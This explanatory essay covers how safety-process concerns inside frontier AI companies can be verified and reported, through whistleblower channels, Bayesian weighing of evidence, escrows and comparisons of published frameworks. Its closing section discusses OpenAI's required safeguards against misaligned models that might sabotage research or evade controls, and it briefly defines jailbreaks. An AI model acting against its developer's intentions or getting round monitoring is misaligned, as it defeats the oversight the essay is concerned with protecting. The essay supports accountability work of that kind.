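# Checking and Reporting Concerns about Safety Processes inside AI Companies

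## What a process concern is and who can receive it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make safety promises, such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, and telling the board when something goes wrong. Outsiders have little evidence of whether a company keeps these promises. Its employees and contractors have more, and some have reported what they saw to managers, boards, legislators and journalists.

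A process concern is a claim that a developer's conduct, decisions or controls fall short of a rule, a promise or reasonable care. An employee raises one by saying that the company launched a model before its safety board had reviewed it. A technical finding is a claim about what a model or system does. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points to research showing that a jailbreak for one language model can work on many others. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

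A process concern is about something people did, or failed to do, on a particular date. The evidence for it is in the company's records and in the memories of current and former staff. The records may have been edited or never made, and the witnesses often have a salary or shares at stake. A reported prompt is easier to check, because anyone with access to the same version of the model can run it again and see whether it works, so the reporter's motives hardly matter. It matters much more who receives a process concern, because nobody can rerun the events and only some recipients can make the company open its files.

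Technical findings can suggest a process failure without proving one. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities after launch, the company may have failed to run the test beforehand. It may also have run the test, seen the result and launched anyway, which would be a different lapse, or run an easier version in good faith.

Many process concerns are about possible breaches of a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Microsoft's framework covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberoperations, and advanced autonomy, and commits the company to publishing each model's risk classification, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores such documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies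 signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to hold back any system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). Companies write their own frameworks and can rewrite them, so anyone checking a concern needs the version in force at the time of the alleged breach. A breach may also be legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that may be taking a clear risk by releasing a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy.

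### The four parts of a process concern

A checker can split a process concern into four parts and test each separately: the rule or promise, what people did or did not do, who knew, and what risk followed. A 2022 case shows why separating them helps. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI had released the model.

Microsoft (2023) described the rule in its response to the UK AI Safety Summit. It said that a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, with processes dating from 2021, reviewed models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release or downstream deployment. Microsoft wrote this after the India test, and someone defending the test could argue that a trial in one country was not a release. A careful checker would therefore still want the board's written procedures from 2022.

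The evidence of what people did is firmer, because Microsoft, which had the most to lose, admitted it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote in an August 2024 letter to OpenAI that the test went ahead before the safety board had approved the model. They wrote that Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, places Microsoft's confirmation after a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, which cannot be right if the letter already described the reversal in 2024.

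It is much less clear who knew about the test. Madhyamam, relaying the *New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both can be true only if the people who gave the advice did not pass it on to leadership, or never learned that Microsoft had gone ahead. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard of the test informally after a board meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. That account alone does not establish whether Altman knew. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

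The risk from the India test seems to have been small. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model itself posed no huge danger. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (TechCrunch, 2026) reports that she was worried about the precedent, because the company has to know that people are following its safety processes reliably as the technology gets more powerful. One could fairly say both that the test harmed nobody and that the company broke its rule, since these claims address different parts of the same concern.

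Sometimes the dispute is over whether the rule applied. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. She also testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff...*, 2026). Someone checking Altman's claim would want the lawyers' advice, or their evidence that they never gave any, and would have little use for a log of the model's test results.

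For a simpler case, suppose a developer's safety framework requires a certain test before every launch. An employee says that the team skipped the test before one launch and that someone recorded it as done.

The rule is the framework's text on the launch date, including any exceptions, such as permission to reuse results from a similar model. To find out what the team did, a checker would look for traces that a real test leaves, such as computing jobs, output files, and messages about the results. If the record shows a completed test but the computing logs show no job, that strongly supports the employee's account. Running the test today would give the model's score but would not show whether anyone had measured it before launch.

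How serious the matter is depends on who knew the test hadn't been run. An engineer who ticked a box because she assumed a colleague had run the test made a mistake, but a manager who told her to tick it did something much worse. Only the risk can be checked like a technical finding, because an outsider with access to the same version of the model can run the missing test. If the model passes, the launch did less harm than people feared, but the company didn't know that when it launched, and its other test records are now worth rechecking.

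### Who can receive a concern

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts recipients into three levels: the employer, a government body such as a regulator, and everyone else, including the press. An internal channel leads to someone at the employer, and an external channel leads to anyone outside it. Recipients within each level differ in what they can do.

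| Recipient | Records it can obtain | Protection for the reporter | Power to order a change | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The team's own | Can keep a name quiet, but may be the subject of the concern | Within the team | None |
| Compliance team | Most company records | Can keep a name confidential and apply company rules against retaliation | Usually recommends | None |
| Board | Any company record it asks for | Can forbid executives to retaliate | Yes, up to replacing the chief executive | Yes, at its discretion |
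| Regulator | Whatever its statute lets it demand | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Often |
| Legislature | Can ask by letter; committees may be able to compel | Little in the single case | Only by passing a law | Yes, including public hearings |
| Support organisation | What the reporter brings | Advice, secure technology, sometimes anonymity | None | Usually leaves this to the reporter |
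| Press | What sources bring | Can withhold a source's name | None | Yes |

The employee could report the skipped test to a compliance team, which could pull the computing logs quickly but may answer to the executives who approved the launch. The employee could instead go to a journalist, who is independent of those executives but cannot access the logs.

A concern can be escalated, or passed to a body with more authority, when it is serious or nobody has resolved it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a sequence for outside evaluators who work within a developer. They would report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to government, though the last step may be hard to arrange while the assessments remain voluntary. The same sequence would suit an employee's concern. Starting inside the company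 gives it a chance to correct the problem early. If the concern is about a false record, it also gives early warning to whoever made it, so the first recipient would do well to secure the logs before asking questions.

Legislators have already acted as recipients. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for information about its whistleblower and conflict-of-interest protections to judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary" (The Verge, 2024). A company can answer such a request with little detail. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee later heard testimony from William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, at a hearing on insiders' views of AI. Tech Policy Press published the transcript.

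Support organisations are the least familiar recipients. Psst.org collects information from insiders and helps them work out what to do next. OAISIS's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask experts whether a worry is well founded, without handing over sensitive material. Pooling reports is also useful. Wilson and colleagues point to the aircraft maker Boeing, where several employees had each seen hazards but, unaware of one another, could not see the whole problem. However, a support organisation counts as an outsider. Under US trade-secret law, an employee may reveal a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected violation, so it matters whether the recipient at the support organisation is a lawyer.

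Reporters also have to decide whether to tell their chosen recipient who they are. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows and promises not to tell. Anonymity protects the sender even if the recipient is careless or disloyal. But an anonymous sender is hard to question unless the channel allows replies, and the recipient cannot easily judge how the sender would know what the report claims. Details in the report may still identify the sender. For example, if only five people could see the test record it describes, the company can narrow its search to those five. Confidential reporting makes a proper interview possible, but the sender has to trust the recipient.

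Microsoft's framework says staff can raise concerns about it through the company's existing channels, "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites that passage beside a score of 75% for speak-up culture. The score rates a written promise and doesn't measure whether staff believe it. One AI employee, answering an anonymous OAISIS survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A few quotations cannot show how common that view is.

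Confidentiality agreements narrow the choice further. They forbid employees to reveal the company's non-public information, while non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, even criticism that reveals nothing. Developers have real secrets to protect from competitors and hostile states. Wilson and colleagues concede that how a company runs a safety test might count as a trade secret, while the result may well not. Knowing that nobody ran the test would seem to help a competitor very little. Employees don't always feel able to make these distinctions, and another respondent to the OAISIS survey believed that even going to the government would have breached the agreements he or she had signed. The fear has some basis. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal*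 report that Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) summarised. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It named neither the organisation nor the information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three were raising a process concern.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees had made these complaints together two years earlier. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names: Hilton, Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had all left OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at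 OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, have only weak duties to share it with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold a company to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the company itself. They asked AI companies to:

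1. make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay or shares (OpenAI's exit agreements had recently put departing employees' equity at stake in this way);
2. provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former staff can take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
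3. support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns with those bodies or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding for a company. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to stay free to go to the public.

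They thought existing law was insufficient because ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In California, as Wilson and colleagues describe the law of the time, an employee was protected for disclosing an illegal act. Someone who reported the skipped test could show that the company had broken its own safety framework, but perhaps not that it had broken the law. New York's law is wider and also covers serious and specific dangers to public health or safety. Legislators have since begun to write protections for AI workers specifically, but in August 2026 Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, still called state law patchy.

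In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Computer Weekly that staff could already raise concerns through an anonymous integrity hotline, a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders, office hours with the leadership, question sessions with the board, and their own managers. All of these routes end inside OpenAI. The signatories had asked for one that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, so by their own terms OpenAI had not met the condition for keeping concerns from the public.

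## What can be inferred from a report that is not yet confirmed

On the first day, a compliance officer who receives the report about the skipped test has only one employee's word for it. She has to decide how seriously to take it before she has pulled the computing logs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can help, mainly because using it requires writing down how strong each piece of evidence is and whether it is really new.

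### Weighing the report of the skipped test

The rule has two inputs. One is the prior, the probability she gave the claim before the report came in. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. With odds in place of percentages, the calculation is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

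These numbers are illustrative, since there seem to be no public figures on how often AI developers skip required tests or how often employees wrongly believe they did. Suppose the officer thinks 5% of launches like this one involve a skipped test that someone recorded as done. The prior odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that an employee would send such a report after 30% of launches with a skipped test, and after 3% of launches where the team ran the test (perhaps because a colleague ran it on a machine the employee couldn't see). The report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

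The figure is lower than many people would expect because skipped tests are rare in this example, so honest mistakes outnumber correct reports. Out of 1,000 launches, 50 would involve a skipped test and lead to 15 reports, while the other 950 would lead to 28 or 29 mistaken ones.

| Evidence the officer has | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
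| The employee's report | 10 | 10 to 19 | about 34% |
| The report, and a colleague who repeats it | 10 × 1.2 | 12 to 19 | about 39% |
| The report, and a colleague who found out separately | 10 × 10 | 100 to 19 | about 84% |
| The report, and a dated record | 10 × 20 | 200 to 19 | about 91% |

The two rows about a colleague differ only in how he got his information. If he looked for the test's output files himself before talking to anyone, his report also has a ratio of 10, and the probability rises to about 84%. If he heard the story from the first employee, he might pass it on in 60% of the cases where it was true and 50% of the cases where it was false. That gives a ratio of 1.2, and the probability rises only slightly, to about 39%. Even ten people repeating the story, at 1.2 each, would have a combined ratio of about 6, which is less than the 10 for one colleague who had checked for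 himself.

The officer has to ask each person who reported the concern how they know, because someone repeating a rumour may write as confidently as someone who opened the folder. Only the colleague who checked provides corroboration, meaning support that does not depend on the person who first made the claim.

Two people can also share a mistake without having spoken. If a test ran on a partner's computers, and both people relied on a dashboard that left out those jobs, both would sincerely report that the test was missing. So the officer should ask what could have misled each of them, and whether the same thing could have misled both. Similarly, three press articles may rest on one unnamed source.

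The dated record in the last row might be a message that the engineer responsible for the test sent a colleague the day before the launch, saying that nobody had run it. It deserves a higher ratio than testimony because the engineer wrote it before any dispute arose and for another purpose. It loses that advantage if the employee could have typed it himself last week, so the officer would want the copy on the company's server. An admission from the accused party can carry even more weight, as Microsoft's admission about the India test did.

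An obvious objection is that the officer made up the numbers. With a prior of 1% instead of 5%, the employee's report would bring her to only 9%, and with a prior of 20% it would bring her to 71%. If she can't defend 5% against either of those figures, she shouldn't quote 34% to anyone. Her comparisons are more reliable because, whatever prior she starts from, the colleague who checked for himself adds far more evidence than the colleague who repeats a story. She can use that difference to decide whom to interview next.

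The person checking a report can choose a first step without knowing precisely how likely it is to be true. Pulling the computing logs takes little effort and could settle most of the matter, so it is worth doing whether the probability is 9% or 71%. Suspending the manager on a one-in-three chance that the report is true would be unfair.

The officer can also learn a little from hearing nothing. If 30% of skipped tests lead to a report, the lack of one should lower her estimate from 5% to about 3.7%. But suppose the manager has frightened the team, so that only 3% of skipped tests lead to a report, and only 0.3% of tests that were actually run lead to a mistaken one. A report would still have a ratio of 10, but the lack of one would lower her estimate only to 4.9%, so it should barely reassure her.

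### Why a recipient should sometimes inspect without a report

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this kind of intimidation as a game with three players. The principal wants to stop misconduct but needs information to know when to intervene. The agent may misbehave. The monitor is the potential whistleblower, who can send the principal a message that nobody can verify. In the skipped-test case, the principal is the compliance officer, the agent is the manager who ordered the false record, and the monitor is the employee.

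If the officer inspects only after a report, the manager can tell from each inspection that the employee talked, even without reading the message. He can therefore warn the employee in advance that he will punish him if the officer inspects. He gives up very little by making this threat, since he never has to carry it out against an employee who keeps quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that principals who respond too readily to messages shut down communication. The officer would then receive no reports, however often teams skipped tests.

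The officer can make an inspection weaker evidence of a report by sometimes inspecting when nobody has reported anything. Suppose the employee sends a report in 10% of months, and the officer inspects after 50% of reports and in 20% of the months without one. Over 100 months, she inspects on average 5 times after a report and 18 times without one. The probability that a given inspection followed a report is therefore 5 in 23, or about 22%. If she inspected only after reports, it would be 100%.

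If a manager punished the employee after every inspection, then almost four times out of five he would now be punishing someone who had not reported. His threat also deters reporting much less, because an employee who says nothing still faces a 20% risk of an inspection and punishment, compared with 50% for one who reports. Reporting adds 30 percentage points to the risk, whereas it would add 100 if the officer inspected after every report and at no other time.

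The drawback is that half of the reports lead to no inspection, which is hard to accept if one of them is about a dangerous launch. The officer could instead follow up every report and inspect in 40% of the quiet periods. This would reveal no more to the manager than before, because what the manager can infer depends on the ratio between the two inspection rates, and 100 to 40 is the same ratio as 50 to 20.

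| Inspects after a report | Inspects without one | Share of all periods with an inspection | Chance that a given inspection followed a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 100% | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| 100% | 40% | 46% | 22% |
| 50% | 20% | 23% | 22% |

That would double her workload, from 23 inspections in 100 periods to 46. It would also protect the employee less well against a manager who retaliated after every inspection, since reporting would then raise the risk of retaliation by 60 percentage points instead of 30. These calculations assume that the reporting rate stays at 10%, although the policy is meant to raise it.

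The officer's random inspections help only if the manager believes they happen. If the officer quietly drops them when money is short, he may eventually notice that every inspection follows a complaint, and his threat will work again. A fixed programme of routine audits would be harder to drop quietly.

### An experiment on reporting in garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a closely related idea in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, which studied workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They added the noise to the record of what workers said, not to the inspections. A university institute interviewed 2,245 workers from two plants by phone, outside working hours. Interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

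The researchers randomly assigned the workers to combinations of three treatments. The control group got plain questions, no extra small talk, and a request to name their team and supervisor.

In the hard garbling treatment, the survey system changed one in five "no" answers to "yes" and left every "yes" unchanged. Interviewers explained this before asking the questions. If the answers leaked, a worker with a "yes" beside her name could say the system had put it there. In another treatment, the interviewer first built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies. In the third, the interviewer did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor.

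Survey researchers have long used a softer version, in which respondents roll a die in private and say "yes" on certain numbers regardless of the truth. Frightened respondents can ignore the die and say "no", and if enough do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. In the factory survey, the system switched the answers, so workers could not undo it.

The analyst can still estimate what share of workers meant "yes". With a switching rate of 20%, the estimate is the recorded share of "yes" answers minus 20 percentage points, divided by 0.8. If 26% of recorded answers are "yes", about 7.5% of workers meant "yes".

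| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's reporting rate | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Increase from hard garbling | 4.5 points (45%) | 4.4 points (290%) | 4.8 points (271%) |
| Estimated rate in all garbled interviews | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Rate the company would have detected through its own channels | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The largest percentage increases start from very low baselines, but the increases in percentage points are still large enough to matter. Going by the bottom two rows, the company's own channels would have picked up about a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report under garbling, and a smaller share of the physical harassment. Building rapport had no statistically significant effect overall. Leaving out the team and supervisor may have slightly raised reports of physical harassment,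 but had no clear effect on reports of threats or sexual harassment.

Garbling may have confused some people into saying "yes". About 9% of the workers in the garbled interviews got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of those workers as having said "no", the increases shrank only to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. They also asked every group, directly and without garbling, another sensitive question about supervisors who blocked requests for leave. Workers who had just had the garbled questions were no more likely than the others to say "yes" to it, which suggests that they had been responding to the protection and not to a generally reassuring interview. The researchers accept that this evidence is not conclusive. They suggest a follow-up with the same script but only 1 forced "yes" in 100, which would give workers the same reassurance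 with hardly any protection.

False accusations are harder to rule out. The researchers assume there were none, and to support this they compare workers on either side of eight years of schooling, an informal cutoff for promotion to supervisor. If ambitious workers were lying to remove a rival, the effect should be larger above the cutoff, but it was not consistently larger. But workers had little to gain from lying here, because senior managers received only overall figures. Workers would be more tempted to lie if a company acted against named managers, though honest workers would also have more to fear.

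The theory suggests how an organisation could get from one situation to the other. According to Boudreau and colleagues' summary, the organisation should begin with mild consequences and make reports less revealing until people are willing to complain. It should then make the consequences more serious without changing how revealing reports are. The experiment covers only the first step.

I expect the basic finding, that people report more when nobody can prove they did, to hold in an AI company too. Its staff also worry about their pay and careers, and they would easily understand the arithmetic.

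The survey method works much less well for a small team of specialists. Suppose that five people could know about the skipped test, and that one of them will say "yes" if the test was skipped and nobody will if it was not. With a 20% switching rate, there is a 67% chance of at least one recorded "yes" even when no test was skipped. Seeing at least one therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, and would raise the officer's estimate of the probability that the test was skipped from 5% to about 7%.

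She could reduce the noise by fixing the number of forced answers in advance, as the researchers tried to do in Bangladesh with 2 in every 10. But in a team of five with exactly one forced "yes", a second "yes" would prove to anyone who saw the results that somebody had complained, and the manager would have five people to suspect.

Garbling also works only for questions with a fixed set of answers. A useful report about a skipped test names the launch, the test and the false entry, and those details point to the people who could have known them. Garbling would work better in a survey asking several hundred staff whether they had seen anyone record a safety test that nobody ran. The board could learn from the answers that it had a problem, but not which launch to look at.

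### Information escrows

Some people would report if they knew that they were not the only one. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, call their difficulty the first-mover disadvantage: whoever speaks first takes the risk alone. They propose an information escrow, a service that holds a report and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. For the skipped test, it would work like this:

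1. The employee writes down what he knows and gives it to an escrow agent, a trusted intermediary. He sets a condition, such as a matching report about the same launch.
2. The agent stores the report and tells nobody, so the company has nothing to react to.
3. A colleague who knows nothing about that deposit makes one of her own.
4. The agent compares the two. If they match, the agent forwards both to the recipient the depositors chose, such as the board or a regulator. If they don't, the agent goes on holding them.

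Ayres and Unkovic mainly use the example of sexual harassment, where a victim's complaint would go to the authorities only after at least one more allegation was made against the same person. They also discuss corporate and public whistleblowing.

An escrow can improve the evidence as well as the reporter's safety. When someone complains openly and a colleague then comes forward, an investigator can't easily tell whether the colleague had separate knowledge or had only heard about the complaint. If two people deposit their accounts without seeing each other's, their evidence is closer to the 84% case than to the 39% case. They may still have heard the same rumour beforehand, so the investigator has to ask them how they learned what they reported.

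Requiring several accusers can backfire, however. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), a preliminary theoretical paper, models a system that adds up accusations to judge whether someone committed at least one offence, and punishes severely if so. Witness reports in the model can become almost worthless, partly because offenders cause witnesses' information to be negatively correlated, so a witness who has seen an offence has reason to think that the others have not. For example, a manager who knows that two accusers would be enough to get him punished might make sure that no more than one person has grounds to accuse him.

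In the factory survey, if at least one worker on a team reported being harassed, the chance that at least one other did too was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that escrows are unlikely to help where victims are this isolated, and that a rule requiring several complaints would miss most cases. But the figures may exaggerate the isolation, because the survey interviewed only about seven workers per team and teams averaged 53. A service that heard from everyone would presumably find more matches.

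### Psst.org's version for technology workers

Psst.org, the support organisation for insiders, runs an escrow called the Safe. It began taking submissions from government and technology workers on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, according to the journalism magazine CJR (2025). Workers can deposit encrypted information and leave it there until others report something similar. Psst also offers to look at a deposit and find the depositor legal, media or psychological support without waiting for a match.

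GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes welcoming small disclosures as a way to make it easier for people who don't think of themselves as whistleblowers to come forward. This could matter a good deal for process concerns, because one engineer may know only that a test job is missing and another only that it was recorded as having run, and neither fact is alarming by itself.

Somebody has to notice that the two deposits are related. At Psst, a person has done this by reading them, so depositors must trust that reader as well as the encryption. Time describes a planned version in which closed, secure language models would match deposits and a human lawyer would read them only after a match, which would better protect depositors whose deposits are not matched. The software would still have to recognise that a missing job and a ticked form concern the same launch, and a wrong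 match would expose a deposit that its author expected to stay sealed.

The Safe must also keep out impostors, since someone with a grudge could otherwise invent the second report. But an ordinary check, such as a message from a work email address, reveals the depositor's identity to the recipient. According to ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, the Harvard lab that built the Safe's infrastructure aims to let depositors prove where they work while revealing as little else about themselves as possible. Such proof makes it harder for an outsider to fabricate a match, but it doesn't show that an employee's report is correct.

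Ed Pierson, who blew the whistle on Boeing's 737 MAX, says in ASML's *Selfhood in the Shadows* that a collective approach like the Safe's might have saved lives. Pierson sits on Psst's board, and there is no way to test his claim about the Boeing case.

### Asking an expert through Third Opinion

An employee may also hold back because he isn't sure anything is wrong. For example, his team may have reused results from an earlier model, and he doesn't know whether that is normal. Third Opinion, the anonymous question service of OAISIS (now called the AI Whistleblower Initiative), is for people in this position.

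The employee might ask an expert when it is reasonable to rely on an earlier model's test results after further training. The expert can answer without knowing the company, the model or the launch. If the expert says the practice is common and sound, the employee may drop the matter without having accused anyone. If the expert says further training often changes the results, the employee will understand the risk better and can explain it to whichever recipient he chooses.

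The expert has no evidence about what the team did. The expert is equally likely to say that skipping the test would be serious whether or not the team skipped it, so this opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that they did. An officer who counted the expert as another witness would make the same mistake as with the lunchtime rumour.

The service could still make later reports more credible by filtering out misunderstandings. In the example, an employee mistakenly reports 3% of the launches where the team did run the test. If expert advice halved that rate without discouraging any true reports, a report's ratio would rise from 10 to 20, and a single report would bring the officer's estimate to about 51% instead of 34%. Whether Third Opinion has this effect is unknown, and a cautious expert could also talk people out of reporting something real.

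### What the services can verify and where they fail

Together, these services can establish that a depositor works where he claims to, that two people gave similar accounts without seeing each other's, and that a concern makes technical sense. They cannot open the company's files, so someone with access still has to look for the missing test job.

An escrow is less likely to produce a match when fewer people know the fact. Suppose five people know that nobody ran the test, one of them has made a deposit, and each of the other four has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance of a match is then about 19%. If only one other person knows, it is 5%. Companies can reduce the number of people who know by restricting access to information, and Time reports that both governments and technology companies are siloing information in this way. They may have good security reasons for it, but it still makes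 a match less likely.

A small group also makes it easier to identify someone who asks for advice. Hundreds of people could ask about reusing test results in general, but only three might ask about reusing one particular test after one unusual change to training. A question sent in the week of a launch can also help identify the asker. If he makes the question vaguer, he gets a vaguer answer. Some kinds of testing have few experts, and one of them may have worked with his team.

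Encryption protects what a deposit contains, but it may not hide that someone made one. Time describes employers that install monitoring software on staff phones and computers and use AI to look for unusual behaviour. An employee who opened the Safe on a work laptop might reveal his visit even if nobody read what he wrote.

Waiting for a matching report also causes delay. A harassment complaint may still be useful a year later, but a warning about a launch loses much of its value once the model is released. An employee who has chosen to wait for a match should therefore also set a date after which he will stop waiting. If the only other person who knew was the one who made the false record, a matching report is unlikely, and the case will depend on the employee's own account and any records that can support it.

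## Checks against the public record

People outside an AI company can compare what it promised with what it later published. Most of them cannot pull the company's computing logs, and they may not know anyone inside who would talk, but they can read its safety framework, the reports it releases with its models, and its statements to governments and journalists. Comparing these sometimes raises a concern that no employee has reported.

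### How the comparison works

A careful check has six steps:

1. Find the text of the promise that was in force on the relevant day, note its date and version number, and save a copy, because companies edit and delete web pages.
2. Establish what triggers the promise. It may cover only some models, some levels of capability or some kinds of launch.
3. Work out which published document ought to exist if the company kept the promise. For a new model this is usually a system card or model card, a report in which the developer describes the model and the tests it ran.
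4. Compare that document with the promise, clause by clause.
5. Ask the company about any gap. It may point to a document that the checker missed.
6. Classify the result as a breach, an ambiguity or no evidence.

The result is a breach if the published documents contradict the promise on every reasonable reading of it, and an ambiguity if the answer depends on the reading. If the documents don't settle the matter, the checker has no evidence, and this should not count for or against the company.

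It is easy to overlook which models a commitment covers. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scope of that first round as models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, such as GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company releasing a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 would therefore have been committed to the tests under the September wording if the model was its best so far, but not under the July wording.

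### What a missing report proves

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives this as an example of a developer not following through, because xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

xAI published the final version of its framework in August, after the launch, so a checker would have to look for the promise in the earlier draft and decide whether that draft was binding. The choice of version also affects a second possible concern. The draft set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, so a checker who used the August text would have no threshold to compare the results against.

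If a company promised to publish its test results at launch, a missing report breaks that promise, and the checker only has to show that the report wasn't public on launch day. If the company promised only to run the tests, a missing report is much weaker evidence of a breach, since the company may have run them without publishing the results.

A missing report is stronger evidence of a skipped test when the company normally publishes on time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there is a 5% chance that the company skipped a required test, and that it never publishes a report when it has skipped the test. If it publishes on time after 90% of the launches it did test, a missing report is ten times as likely when it skipped the test as when it ran it, and the probability that it skipped the test rises to about 34%. If it publishes on time after only half of them, a missing report is twice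 as likely, and the probability rises to about 10%.

A report published a month after launch would show that the company tested the model at some point, but not that it did so before launch, unless the report dated the tests.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched it without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

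The rule comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in areas such as cybersecurity. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table lists the risk and the safeguards for each level in separate columns.

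In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These are controls for a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. In the risk column, OpenAI says a model that could get around its technical controls might stop the company from tracking other risks. That sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. The dispute is about whether this condition also applies to the safeguards in the next column.

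The rule fairly clearly applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The company had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI could have argued that a precautionary rating doesn't trigger the rule, but it did not, and it called the safeguards associated with the rating a necessary precaution.

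If the rule applied, the card should therefore describe adequate safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote that for five months it had been monitoring its models' internal use, but only after the fact. It said this did not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, uses these reports to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also mentioned other work on alignment and testing, but did not claim that it met the High standard. So on the Midas Project's reading of the rule, OpenAI came close to admitting in the card that it had broken the rule.

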